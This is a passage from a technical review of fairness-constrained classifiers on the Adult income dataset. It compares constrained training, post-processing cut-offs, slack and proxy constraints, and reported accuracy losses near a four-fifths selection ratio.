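The result is again a randomised classifier, but a much smaller one. Cotter and colleagues proved that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough for m constraints, so two models are enough if the only requirement is that women's rate be at least 0.8 times men's. The guarantee covers the true rates, not their smooth approximations, and holds on the training data. It again assumes an idealised solver, but in practice Cotter and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent. They also tested versions that produce a single fixed model, which have no guarantee. None of these methods requires sex at prediction time.

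A neural network can meet the target on its training records but miss it on new people. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) therefore has the player that sets the penalties measure violations on a separate validation set, while the learner uses only the training set. *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) also uses the smooth rates for only one player, but it keeps the standard form of the game and proves that this form converges, which the earlier work had not done.

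Khatti and colleagues return to a single problem with no game. They write the ratio requirement as

τ × (men's average of φ) ≤ (women's average of φ)

together with the same condition with the sexes exchanged. The function φ is a smoothed step. It begins as a ramp that is 0 below a distance of −0.5 from the cut-off, 1 above +0.5, and a straight line in between. They then round off its corners by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number.

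The curve must be steep to approximate a yes-or-no decision. The network for Adult outputs a number between 0 and 1, so every output is within 0.5 of a cut-off of 0.5. Without scaling, the sigmoid, another common smooth step, gives someone with an output of 0.6 a value of 0.52 and someone with an output of 0.4 a value of 0.48. Multiplying the distances from the cut-off by 50 changes these values to 0.993 and 0.007, which are close to a true yes and no. With that scaling, the ratio on Adult's training records closely matched the required ratio.

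Khatti and colleagues support this with a theorem stating that if everyone's smooth value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the smooth parity gap is at most ε, then the true gap is at most ε + γ. The proof drops a factor of two, and a bound of ε + 2γ is safe. For example, if every man has a value of 0.9 and every woman 0.1, then γ is 0.1 and the smooth gap is 0.8, but the true gap is 1, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.9. The condition on γ is a more serious limitation. Even with the sigmoid scaled by 50, γ = 0.05 requires that nobody have an output between about 0.44 and 0.56, and many people in Adult are borderline. The theorem explains why steep curves help, but it is unlikely to guarantee much about a classifier trained on this dataset.

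The constraint is not convex, so the solver may also settle on weights that are not the best available. Training is slow, averaging 6.3 hours per run on Adult with the smoothed step and 2.5 hours with the covariance constraint, both on a laptop. Khatti and colleagues argue that this still takes less computation than adding a penalty for disparity to the loss, because one has to try many penalty sizes to reach a particular ratio. On a dataset of law students, a larger penalty did not reliably reduce the disparity. Cotter and colleagues also prefer constraints, because a requirement such as "at least 0.8" keeps its meaning when other requirements are added. Khatti and colleagues' network takes sex as an input, so it needs each person's sex at prediction time, although the constraint itself does not require this.

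Some methods constrain only the training data. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) applies this approach to boosting, which combines the votes of many simple rules and trains each new rule with extra weight on the records that earlier ones got wrong. Before training each rule, the method changes these weights as little as possible to balance them between the groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove an upper bound on the training error, which rises the more the weights have to change. If every rule is ten points better than chance, the training error after 100 rounds is at most 14%. If rebalancing could reduce that margin by four points, the bound rises to 49%. Balanced weights do not guarantee balanced predictions, and Asiaee and Aryan leave that question to experiments, including some on Adult.

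### Changing the cut-offs afterwards

The simplest alternative, called post-processing, leaves training unchanged. It ranks men and women separately by an ordinary classifier's scores and sets a cut-off for each sex.

Adult's training set contains about 9,800 women with complete records. If a cut-off selects 20% of the men, a target of 0.8 requires selecting at least 16% of the women, so one lowers the women's cut-off until it selects the top 1,570 or so by score. Repeating this for every possible men's cut-off and comparing the results gives the most accurate pair of cut-offs. The search takes seconds, and it requires no gradients because it counts the actual decisions.

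The cut-offs therefore meet the target exactly on the records used to choose them, apart from ties and rounding, even if the scores are poor. Selection rates for new people will differ because of sampling error, but the difference should be small because only two cut-offs are fitted. If a cut-off selects 16% of 9,800 women, its selection rate in the population should be within about 0.7 percentage points of that. Choosing the cut-offs on records that were not used to train the classifier is safer, because a flexible model often gives more extreme scores to the people it was trained on.

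Equal selection rates are easier to reach than equal error rates when each group has its own cut-off. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and these pairs trace out the group's ROC curve. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) explains that strictly equal error rates require a single point that is achievable for every group. For all groups but one, the classifier may then have to make some predictions at random and be less accurate than it could be. Equal selection rates don't require a shared point, so men and women can each use the point on their own curve that gives the target rate, with random choice needed only to break ties.

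Agarwal and colleagues object that post-processing needs the protected attribute at prediction time and is not guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier. The second objection is consistent with the proof that separate cut-offs are optimal, because that proof assumes the scores are the true probabilities. Men make up 85% of the high earners in Adult's complete records, so a simple logistic regression may learn mostly what distinguishes high-earning men. If it ranks women badly, changing their cut-off will select the wrong women, and retraining with different weights could do better. If the model is flexible and well fitted, retraining should gain little.

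The need to know each person's sex at prediction time is harder to avoid. US law forbids different cut-offs for men and women in employment tests, and an organisation may not have recorded its applicants' sex. A substitute that doesn't use recorded sex, such as the group-blind version of Celis and colleagues' method, needs a good model of sex as well as of income, and an error in either can lower the accuracy or move the ratio away from its target.

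## Measured accuracy on Adult when statistical rate is enforced

Recent neural networks have lost about two to four percentage points of accuracy on Adult when trained to bring men's and women's selection rates closer together. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from an ordinary network with 85.6% accuracy and a parity gap of 16.5 points. They retrained it with each of five penalties for treating the sexes differently. Accuracy fell to between 81.8% and 83.3%, and the resulting statistical rate was between 0.81 and 0.98.

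Two older papers also give both numbers for men and women on Adult. Celis and colleagues tested their method of bounded problems in 2018 and, in 2020, tested a later method on data with deliberate errors in the sex column. A dash in the table means the results don't include that figure.

| Study and method | Model | Random splits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistical rate before | Statistical rate after |
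|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: penalty on average scores | Neural network | 10 | 85.6% | 82.4% | – | 0.81 |
| Same: penalty on internal representations | Neural network | 10 | 85.6% | 81.9% | – | 0.86 |
| Same: mutual information penalty | Neural network | 10 | 85.6% | 81.8% | – | 0.90 |
| Same: HSIC, another dependence penalty | Neural network | 10 | 85.6% | 82.9% | – | 0.96 |
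| Same: Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | Neural network | 10 | 85.6% | 83.3% | – | 0.98 |
| Celis and colleagues, 2018: statistical rate constrained | Naive Bayes | 5 (70/30) | 83% | 77% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Same: false discovery rate constrained as well | Naive Bayes | 5 (70/30) | 83% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Same: covariance limit | – | 5 (70/30) | – | 79% | – | 0.83 |
| Celis and colleagues, 2020: target 0.7, noisy sex column | Logistic regression | 50 (70/30) | 80% | 77% | 0.31 | 0.74 |
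| Same: target 0.9 | Logistic regression | 50 (70/30) | 80% | 76% | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Starting accuracies range from 80% to 85.6% because the studies used different models and attributes, so the drop in accuracy within each row is more informative than comparing final accuracies across studies.

### Checking the recent figures

Liu and colleagues used penalties that have no target ratio and chose the size of each by cross-validation. Most of the networks had ratios well above 0.8. Some penalties also reduce accuracy more than others for the same gain in ratio, which is why the network with the lowest ratio lost more accuracy than the two with ratios above 0.95.

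Two of the ratios do not fit the parity gaps reported for the same penalties. The Cauchy–Schwarz network's ratio of 0.9775 allows a gap of at most 2.25 points, even if the network selects every member of one sex, but its reported gap is 2.42 points. The HSIC network's ratio of 0.96 and gap of 2.66 points would require it to select about 70% of one sex, which is impossible at 83% accuracy when only 24% of people have high incomes.

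One possible explanation is that the gaps compare average scores while the ratios compare yes/no decisions, since the paper mentions both ways of calculating a gap. If the gaps describe decisions and the ratios are wrong, the main finding probably still holds, because a gap of 2.66 points means a ratio of at least 0.82 as long as the network selects at least 15% of one sex.

The Cauchy–Schwarz result is also surprising because the network selected the two sexes at similar rates and had true positive rates for them only 2.3 points apart. High earners are much rarer among women, so the most accurate way to select, say, 17% of each sex would normally find a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. Bringing the women's share down to the men's means passing over some high-earning women in favour of low-earning ones, which lowers accuracy. Yet this network was the most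 accurate of the five, so its measured accuracy loss of 2.3 points may be too low.

Even the baseline accuracy is uncertain by about a percentage point. Liu and colleagues report 85.6% for the ordinary network in their experiments on sex and 84.4% in their experiments on race, although both predict the same label. The difference is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviations over ten splits are only about 0.3 points. The experiments may have used different attributes or settings.

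Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared five methods on Adult at ten settings each, averaging over five runs. They measured disparity by the parity gap and plotted the accuracies without listing their values, so the paper does not give an exact accuracy loss at a ratio of 0.8. It summarises each method's trade-off curve by an area, which is larger when the curve combines high accuracy with small gaps.

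| Method | Area on Adult |
|---|---|
| New method: trains a network so that its scores suit later changes of cut-off | 0.801 |
| Ordinary training, then separate cut-offs for men and women | 0.785 |
| FairBiNN: separate layers for accuracy and fairness | 0.755 |
| EPO: balances accuracy and fairness as two objectives | 0.724 |
| YOTO: one network trained for every setting at once | 0.649 |

The difference between the top two is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.04, and Sakata and Fukuchi do not claim that the new method's curve beats separate cut-offs on Adult. Both methods also had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers chose models for these two methods by the same kind of area, calculated on validation data, but chose the EPO and YOTO models by their loss.

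### The 2018 experiment

Celis and colleagues used the 45,222 complete records and set the slack ε to 0.01. They estimated the probabilities with Gaussian naive Bayes and averaged the results over five random 70/30 splits. Accuracy fell from 83% to 77% when they constrained the statistical rate.

Predicting "no" for everyone gives an accuracy of 75.2%, so the constrained classifier's 77% is less than two points above that baseline. The unconstrained classifier was about eight points above it, so the constraint removed roughly three quarters of the gain over the baseline.

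Celis and colleagues think the likely cause is their very simple probability model, naive Bayes, and their other results support this. Two rival methods that constrained error rates instead of selection rates reached 85% accuracy, two points more than naive Bayes reached without any constraint. Naive Bayes counts "Husband" in one column and "Married" in another as separate evidence, which tends to push scores towards 0 or 1. Borderline people are then harder to identify for a method that relies on finding them.

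For the three methods aimed at statistical rate, Celis and colleagues included only classifiers whose observed rate was at least 0.8, which also affects the result. The constrained classifiers averaged 0.89, so the six-point loss probably overstates what this method would lose at exactly 0.8, the usual target.

The row for Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit is unreliable. It lists a mean accuracy of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.28, while the other methods have standard deviations of at most 0.13. The accuracies on the five splits can average 0.79 and vary that much only if at least one is above 0.9. No method in the experiment averaged more than 0.85, so 0.28 is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps for 0.03. The mean is doubtful too, because the error-rate ratios in the same row suggest an accuracy nearer 0.7.

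The 44% accuracy with two constraints is much lower than the accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone. Celis and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of combining accuracy with several fairness measures, but a classifier can meet both constraints with much higher accuracy. Suppose it selected 5% of men and 4% of women, and a fifth of its positive predictions were wrong in each group. It would have a statistical rate of 0.8, equal false discovery rates, and an accuracy of about 78%.

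The method seems instead to have selected most people of both sexes. Selecting everyone gives a statistical rate of 1 and false discovery rates of 69% for men and 89% for women, a ratio of 0.78. That comes close to satisfying both constraints, but the accuracy is only 25%.

### Who was selected, and who was misclassified

A higher ratio can come from selecting more women or fewer men. Celis and colleagues report only ratios between the sexes, but one can calculate each sex's approximate rates from them. In the unconstrained classifier, one sex's false positive rate is 0.30 times the other's. The true negative rates, which are 1 minus the false positive rates, have a ratio of 0.94. The only false positive rates that fit both ratios are 8.4% and 2.5%, and the higher rate must be men's to match the other results.

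The same calculation gives the true positive rates, and the remaining quantities follow from the shares of high earners in the complete records. The results are approximate because the reported ratios are rounded averages over five splits, but they match the reported accuracies to within about one percentage point.

| Estimated from the 2018 ratios | Men, unconstrained | Men, constrained | Women, unconstrained | Women, constrained |
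|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 22% | 31% | 7% | 37% |
| High earners selected | 52% | 66% | 44% | 81% |
| Low earners selected | 8% | 16% | 3% | 31% |
| Positive predictions that are wrong | 26% | 35% | 31% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 78% | 91% | 70% |

The ratio rose because the constrained classifier selected about five times as many women. It also selected more men, but the women's selection rate still rose above the men's. It selected about a third of the people in the data, although only a quarter have high incomes. If the men's rate had stayed at 22%, a women's rate of 17.5% would have been enough for a ratio of 0.8.

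Nearly all the lost accuracy came from predictions about women. Accuracy for women fell by about 21 points, to well below the 88.6% that comes from predicting that no woman is a high earner. High-earning women benefited, since the classifier correctly identified 81% of them instead of 44%, but three quarters of its positive predictions for women were wrong.

The false positive rates became closer as a ratio, but the gap between them grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15, and women now had the higher rate. Reporting only the ratio would make this change look like an improvement.

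Some error rates also differed more between men and women in Liu and colleagues' penalized networks. The ordinary network's true positive rates for the two groups differed by 8.4 points. Under four of the five penalties, all but Cauchy–Schwarz, the difference grew to between 12 and 20 points. In all five penalized networks, the share of positive predictions that were correct differed between the sexes by 25 to 37 points.

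Some of that last difference is unavoidable. If a classifier selects 15% of women when only 10.9% have high incomes, at most 73% of its positive predictions for women can be right. The same limit does not apply to men, because 30.4% of them have high incomes.

The modern penalties probably changed selection rates differently from the 2018 method. The ratio of 0.86 and gap of 2.5 points under the penalty on internal representations imply selection rates of about 17% for men and 15% for women. The ordinary network had a gap of 16.5 points, so if its ratio was about a third, as in the 2018 study, it selected about 25% of men and 8% of women. The penalty would then have lowered the men's rate about as much as it raised the women's.

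That is probably inefficient, because the most accurate rule would change men's predictions less and select more borderline women. Some of the 3.7 points this network lost may therefore have been avoidable.

### Errors in the sex column

In the 2020 experiment, Celis and colleagues randomly recorded about 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women, in both the training and the test data. Their method assumes these error rates are known and adjusts the constraint for them. It uses the recorded sex during training but not to make predictions.

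With a target statistical rate of 0.9, the method that adjusts for the errors reached a rate of 0.85, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. A constraint with the same target but no adjustment also had 76% accuracy, but its rate was only 0.68. A competing method designed for noisy data matched the rate of 0.85 at one setting, but its accuracy was only 67%.

The final accuracy of 76% is about what one gets by predicting "no" for everyone in the full file. The unconstrained classifier was only four points above that baseline, so the constraint removed nearly all of a small gain. Celis and colleagues used a version of Adult with 18 yes/no attributes, which leaves out much of the detail in the original columns. With so little predictive information, even a modest change in selection rates can eliminate the classifier's advantage over the baseline.

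The recorded ratios also make the groups look more equal than they were, because Celis and colleagues calculated them from the incorrect sex column. At these error rates, about 22% of the people recorded as women are men, and about 14% of those recorded as men are women. This mixing brings the measured selection rates closer together. A measured ratio of 0.85 corresponds to about 0.77 between the true groups, and the unconstrained classifier's measured ratio of 0.31 corresponds to about 0.06.

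Accuracy therefore fell by four points while the true ratio rose from near zero, with almost no women selected, to nearly four-fifths. This is weak evidence about the loss for a classifier that has all of Adult's attributes and a correct sex column.

### Constrained training and separate cut-offs compared

Agarwal and colleagues reported an early, more optimistic result. They tested their reweighting game on the full Adult file with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, training on 75% of the records and testing on the rest. They varied the permitted difference between each sex's selection rate and the overall rate from 0.001 to 0.1. Across their four datasets, they found that almost all the methods could greatly reduce or remove disparity "without much impact on classifier accuracy".

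They plotted the results without giving the numbers and did not report the ratio. On such a plot, even a three-point loss in accuracy would look small beside a disparity that falls from nearly 20 points to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that their method, the reweighting game, matched or beat the alternatives, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Using separate cut-offs for each group removed the disparity but sometimes gave a higher error rate than the reweighting game at a similar level of disparity. Reweighting the records once before training was efficient but often left substantial disparity.

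In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt argue that comparisons like this have often been unfair to separate cut-offs. Researchers typically use cut-offs to make the groups exactly equal but require only approximate equality from a rival method. They also compare methods built on different underlying models, so a method can appear to handle fairness better because it started with better scores. The 2018 results have the second problem, since the naive Bayes classifier was less accurate than its rivals before any constraint was applied.

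Cruz and Hardt remove the fairness adjustment before comparing models. They take each model trained for fairness and set a separate cut-off for each group to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are. They then pick the model with the most accurate scores and adjust its cut-offs again for each permitted level of disparity.

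They trained 1,000 models on each dataset, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings for each. They evaluated about 11,000 models in total, across 11 scenarios. In every scenario, the most accurate model, once its cut-offs were adjusted, matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals.

On three of the study's five main census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had been trained with a fairness method, though separate cut-offs then made the remaining adjustment for fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain these gains, since Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

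Cruz and Hardt's main experiments used newer census data rather than Adult, and they required equal true and false positive rates across four racial groups rather than enforcing statistical rate. The dataset closest to Adult is ACSIncome, a modern counterpart with 1.6 million records.

The conclusion should still carry over fairly well. Separate cut-offs are also optimal for a target ratio if the scores are accurate probabilities. In Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison on Adult, cut-offs did better than the three methods that build fairness into training. The main reason for caution is that Adult is smaller, and a model trained on so few high-earning women may rank women poorly.

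Weak baselines remain a problem in new papers. Asiaee and Aryan compared their boosting method with Agarwal and colleagues' method on Adult over ten random 80/20 splits, with both set to equalise true positive rates. Agarwal and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 76.1% with a standard deviation of zero, and no difference between the sexes. Those are the results of a classifier that selects nobody, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how well the method can work.

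Asiaee and Aryan's method reduced the difference in true positive rates from 18.5 to 4.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.1%. But training stopped after about ten rules instead of the usual 100, because new rules were no longer useful. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to the short training as well as the fairness requirement.

Jiang and Dobriban give another reason not to treat the 2018 losses as typical. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, they found that adjusting a trained classifier's predictions outperformed Celis and colleagues' method when several fairness requirements applied at once.

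### The likely loss near a ratio of 0.8

For a flexible model with all of Adult's attributes, the best estimate is that enforcing statistical rate lowers accuracy by two to four percentage points, from about 85.5% to between 81.5% and 83.5%. This estimate relies mainly on Liu and colleagues' networks. Their results have some internal inconsistencies, but they come from ten splits and start from an accuracy typical of good models on Adult. The six-point loss from 2018 comes from a poor probability model that selected far more people than necessary.

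The accuracy loss is more likely to fall in the lower half of the range when the statistical rate is exactly 0.8. Four of Liu and colleagues' five networks went well past that ratio, and changing the first borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least. Using a separate cut-off for each group on a well-fitted model might lose less than two percentage points of accuracy, but none of these studies reports that result for Adult.

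In the standard test set of 15,060 people, a loss of two to four points means about 300 to 600 more wrong predictions. This loss is roughly a fifth to two fifths of the classifier's accuracy gain over predicting "no" for everyone. Accuracy fell less on ACSIncome, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, when Liu and colleagues applied the same penalties to the parity gap between men and women, which was initially 10 points.

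## The target ratio and the slack in the constraint

The estimated accuracy loss of two to four percentage points near a ratio of 0.8 depends on how strictly a researcher enforces that ratio. The target τ is the required ratio, and the slack ε is how far below τ a solution can fall and still be accepted. Some methods instead limit the gap between the groups' rates or a covariance, neither of which corresponds to a fixed ratio. A classifier can also meet the target on the training data but miss it on new data.

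### Accuracy as the target rises

In 2018, Celis and colleagues tested their method on Adult at ten targets, from τ = 0.1 to τ = 1.0. Accuracy fell as the ratio on the test data rose, but it stayed above 75%, which is about the accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone. The averages in the previous section give two points on this curve, 83% accuracy at a ratio of 0.33 and 77% at 0.89. A straight line between them drops about 1.1 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the ratio and passes through 78% at 0.8. If accuracy falls faster at higher targets, as expected from theory, the true accuracy at 0.8 was somewhat higher than 78%.

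Setting τ at or below 0.33 should not reduce accuracy, because the unconstrained classifier already had a ratio of 0.33. Accuracy begins to fall when τ passes that ratio, the only point where we should expect a bend in the plot of accuracy against τ.

Nothing comparable happens at τ = 0.8. If a classifier selects 20% of men, raising τ from 0.79 to 0.81 requires it to select about 20 more of the 4,890 women in the standard test set, an increase of 0.4 percentage points. If each extra point on the women's rate lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.1, this change adds about six errors among 15,060 people.

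On the averaged curve for Adult, accuracy sometimes seems to improve as the ratio rises. Celis and colleagues attribute these reversals to averaging over five random splits of the data, since accuracy moves in only one direction within each split. A small bump near 0.8 would therefore be no reason to prefer that target.

The ratio a method reaches may also differ from the one requested. On Adult, the two ratios were almost always close. On a German credit dataset of about 1,000 people, the method met nearly every target and fell short only near 1, where it reached about 0.98. It did worse on COMPAS, probably because the simple probability model fitted those data badly. In the 2020 experiment with errors in the sex column, raising the target from 0.7 to 0.9 raised the measured ratio only from 0.74 to 0.85, while accuracy fell by about one point. That loss would look about half as steep plotted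 against the requested ratio as against the measured one.

### Slack and gaps expressed as ratios

The 2018 method guarantees, apart from errors in its probability estimates, that

lowest rate ≥ τ × highest rate − ε

Dividing both sides by the highest rate gives the guarantee for the ratio:

statistical rate ≥ τ − ε / (highest rate)

The same slack therefore weakens the guarantee more when the classifier selects fewer people. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed ratio is 0.76 if the highest selection rate is 25%, but only 0.60 if it is 5%. If the highest rate is 1.25% or less, a classifier can select no women and still satisfy the condition.

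A limit on the parity gap behaves in a similar way. If the two rates may differ by at most g, then

statistical rate ≥ 1 − g / (highest rate)

| Highest selection rate | Ratio guaranteed by τ = 0.8 with ε = 0.01 | Ratio guaranteed by a gap of at most 0.05 | Ratio guaranteed by a gap of at most 0.01 | Gap that equals a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 10 points |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 5 points |
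| 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 4 points |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2 points |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 point |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.4 points |

On Adult, the slack of 0.01 does little harm at the usual settings. The constrained classifiers whose rates we could estimate in the previous section selected about 17% to 31% of men, for which the guaranteed ratio is 0.74 to 0.77. Letting the women's rate fall one percentage point short saves only about 0.1 points of accuracy if λ is 0.1. The slack would matter much more for a classifier that selects 2% of men.

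A smaller slack takes more computation. If the highest rate is 20%, keeping the shortfall in the ratio itself to 0.01 requires an ε of 0.002, so the 2018 method would have to solve 400 problems instead of 80. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* gives a general version of this conversion, in which the largest possible shortfall in the ratio is the slack divided by an assumed minimum for how often each group is selected. If that minimum is 5%, limiting the shortfall to 0.01 means solving 1,600 problems.

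Celis and colleagues' 2020 method applies the slack δ to the ratio, requiring the lowest estimated rate to be at least (τ − δ) times the highest. With τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, the estimated ratio is at least 0.79 however few people the classifier selects. The two papers are largely by the same researchers and both use a target of τ, but the same numerical slack permits quite different ratios.

### Comparing a gap paper with a ratio paper

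Suppose one paper limits the gap to 0.05 and another requires a ratio of 0.8. These are equally strict if the classifier selects 25% of men. At 31%, the gap limit is stricter, because it guarantees a ratio of 0.84. At 17%, it guarantees only 0.71, so the ratio requirement is stricter. A reader who does not know the selection rates cannot tell which requirement is stricter, so a smaller accuracy loss in one paper is weak evidence that its method is better.

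A classifier can also meet the gap limit, but not the ratio requirement, by selecting proportionally fewer people from both groups. For example, a classifier that selects 20% of men and 10% of women fails both requirements. If it selects 10% and 5% instead, it meets the gap limit exactly, although women are still half as likely as men to be selected. On data such as Adult, where positive labels are the minority, a gap limit therefore further favors classifiers that select few people.

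A single plot of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on Adult covers limits corresponding to gaps between the sexes of 0.15 to 15 percentage points. If the men's rate is 25%, the tightest limit allows a ratio as low as 0.99, and the loosest allows one as low as 0.40. The tightest limit is therefore far stricter than the four-fifths target, while the loosest barely improves on an ordinary classifier.

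Celis and colleagues note that a permitted gap of 0 is the same requirement as a target ratio of 1. With a slack of 0.01, a target ratio of 1 requires "lowest rate ≥ highest rate − 0.01", which limits the gap to one percentage point.

### Why a covariance limit has no fixed ratio

A limit on the gap between selection rates can be converted to a ratio once the rates are known, but the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues cannot, because it depends on the groups' average scores and not on where the cut-off falls.

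Suppose men's and women's scores both average −2 and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 2 for men and 1.5 for women. The classifier selects everyone with a score above 0, which is 16% of men and 9% of women, a ratio of 0.57. Adding 2 to every score makes it select half of each group, for a ratio of 1. Subtracting 2 instead makes it select 2.3% of men and 0.4% of women, for a ratio of 0.17. The covariance between sex and score is zero in all three cases.

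A second problem is that the covariance depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score halves the covariance but leaves everyone on the same side of the cut-off, so a classifier can meet a tighter limit without changing any predictions. The limit alone does not prevent this, although ordinary training makes it less likely because smaller scores fit the labels less well.

*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives an equivalent constraint from a limit Δ on the parity gap. The derivation assumes that every score lies between −M and M and replaces each yes/no count with a straight line that is never below it. The result is

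|men's average score − women's average score| ≤ M × (Δ − 1)

The formula no longer includes the cut-off, and the paper folds M into a limit that the researcher can adjust freely. Taken literally, the formula guarantees nothing. For any Δ below 1, the right-hand side is negative, but an absolute difference cannot be negative. Even if the averages are exactly equal, the formula only guarantees a gap of at most 100 percentage points, which is true of every classifier.

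### The proxy on Adult

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, measured how far proxies can differ from the real gap. They trained on 10,000 Adult records and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times. They kept nine attributes, removed sex, and set each method's fairness limit to require perfect equality. The table compares a linear model with one that can draw curved boundaries. The proxy column gives the difference in average scores on the test data.

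| Method | Model | Proxy value | Actual gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Linear | 0.86 | 25 points | 19% |
| No constraint | Flexible | 0.52 | 21 points | 18% |
| Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit | Linear | 0.00 | 0 points | 24% |
| Same | Flexible | 0.02 | 20 points | 18% |
| Another limit on average scores | Flexible | 0.08 | 21 points | 18% |
| Cotter and colleagues' game with true counts | Flexible | 0.10 | 2 points | 24% |
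| SearchFair, the new method | Flexible | 0.02 | 1 point | 24% |
| Predict "no" for everyone | – | 0.00 | 0 points | 24% |

With the flexible model, the covariance limit brought the proxy almost to zero but only narrowed the gap to 20 points, from 21 without the constraint. Anyone who saw only the proxy and the error rate would conclude that equality on Adult can be achieved without losing accuracy.

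Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can equalise the averages by drastically changing the scores of a few people, with little loss of accuracy. A linear model has less freedom to do this.

The linear model failed in a different way, closing the gap by selecting practically nobody, as did every other linear model trained for equal selection. With no one selected, the gap is zero and the condition "lowest rate ≥ 0.8 × highest rate" holds as 0 ≥ 0, although the statistical rate is undefined. Equality does not require losing that much accuracy, since the networks in the previous section were 82% to 83% accurate at ratios above 0.8. The demand for exact equality and the reduced set of attributes probably both contributed to the loss. The unconstrained models were only five or six points more accurate than predicting "no", so they had little accuracy to lose.

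In a smaller test with 1,000 training records from Adult, Lohaus and colleagues varied both the fairness limit and the strength of a penalty on complex models. When the penalty was weak, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the gap, and the classifier's fairness depended on the penalty instead.

How the researchers chose these settings also mattered. In the main experiment, they picked the settings with the highest accuracy in cross-validation. When they instead picked the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the proxy methods became about as fair as SearchFair on most of the six datasets. Two papers that use the same covariance limit on the same data could therefore report very different gaps because they tuned their models differently.

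Proxies that follow the yes/no decision more closely can also have problems. Lohaus and colleagues tested the convex and concave limits from *Fairness-aware Classification*, which come with a guarantee about the real gap. On a synthetic dataset, no classifier satisfied both limits unless the permitted gap was above 1.13 in both directions. No gap can exceed 1, so the guarantee ruled nothing out.

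SearchFair still trains with a proxy, but it sets the strength of the proxy penalty by measuring the real gap in selection rates, which makes relying on a proxy much less risky. It finds one strength at which men are selected at a higher rate and another at which women are, tries the midpoint, and keeps halving the interval. Under some technical conditions, the real gap changes continuously with the penalty strength, so some strength in between gives equal rates. The same search could stop at a ratio of 0.8 instead.

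### From training records to new people

Even a constraint on the true rates applies only to the records used to enforce it. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* reports that a classifier that meets an 80% requirement in training will "not quite" meet it on new data.

A neural network was trained on Adult 100 times. The constraint required the selection rates of women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 0.8 times the overall rate. The violation in the table is the largest shortfall in any group's selection rate.

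| Training method | Training error | Test error | Violation where enforced | Violation on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10.2% | 15.6% | 7.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Constraint enforced on all training records | 13.2% | 15.6% | 0 | 1.1 points |
| Half the records for fitting, half for enforcing | 11.0% | 16.9% | 0 | 0.5 points |

The constrained network met the requirement exactly in training and missed it by 1.1 percentage points on the test set. If the overall selection rate was 20%, the worst-off group had a rate of about 14.9% instead of the required 16%. If that group was women, the men's rate was about 22.5% and the statistical rate about 0.66. About half of the shortfall from 0.8 arises because the constraint compares each group with everyone, not women with men.

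The constraint raised the training error by three points and left the test error unchanged. This is weak evidence that the four-fifths requirement doesn't reduce accuracy on new people, because the researchers deliberately chose a network more complex than Adult requires so that it would overfit. Without a constraint, its error was 5.4 points higher on the test set than in training. The constraint may have prevented some of that overfitting, which would have offset the error it added. In a well-tuned network, there would be less overfitting to prevent, so the offset would be smaller.

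Enforcing the constraint on separate records roughly halved the violation but raised the test error by 1.3 points. At least some of that increase probably came from fitting the network to half as many records. A variant of the training game gave similar results, with violations of 1.3 and 0.8 points.

Separate records help because they are used only to set the penalties. The four constraints need only a few penalties, which are less likely to overfit than a network's thousands of weights. The paper's theoretical limit on the difference between enforced and actual violations therefore depends on the number of constraints and the number of separate records, not on the complexity of the network. For this experiment, that limit would be at least about three percentage points, so the measured violations are more informative than the theorem.

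The test set also has sampling error. If a classifier selects 20% of the 10,170 men and 16% of the 4,890 women in the standard test set, its measured ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86. At rates of 5% and 4%, the interval widens to about 0.67 to 0.93. At selection rates near 20%, the measured ratio must be about 0.85 to give 95% confidence that the true ratio is at least 0.8.

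Adding that margin by moving the ratio from 0.80 to 0.85 raises the share of women selected by one percentage point, which lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points when λ is 0.1. Even if every added selection were a mistake, accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 points.

### Random splits and data preparation

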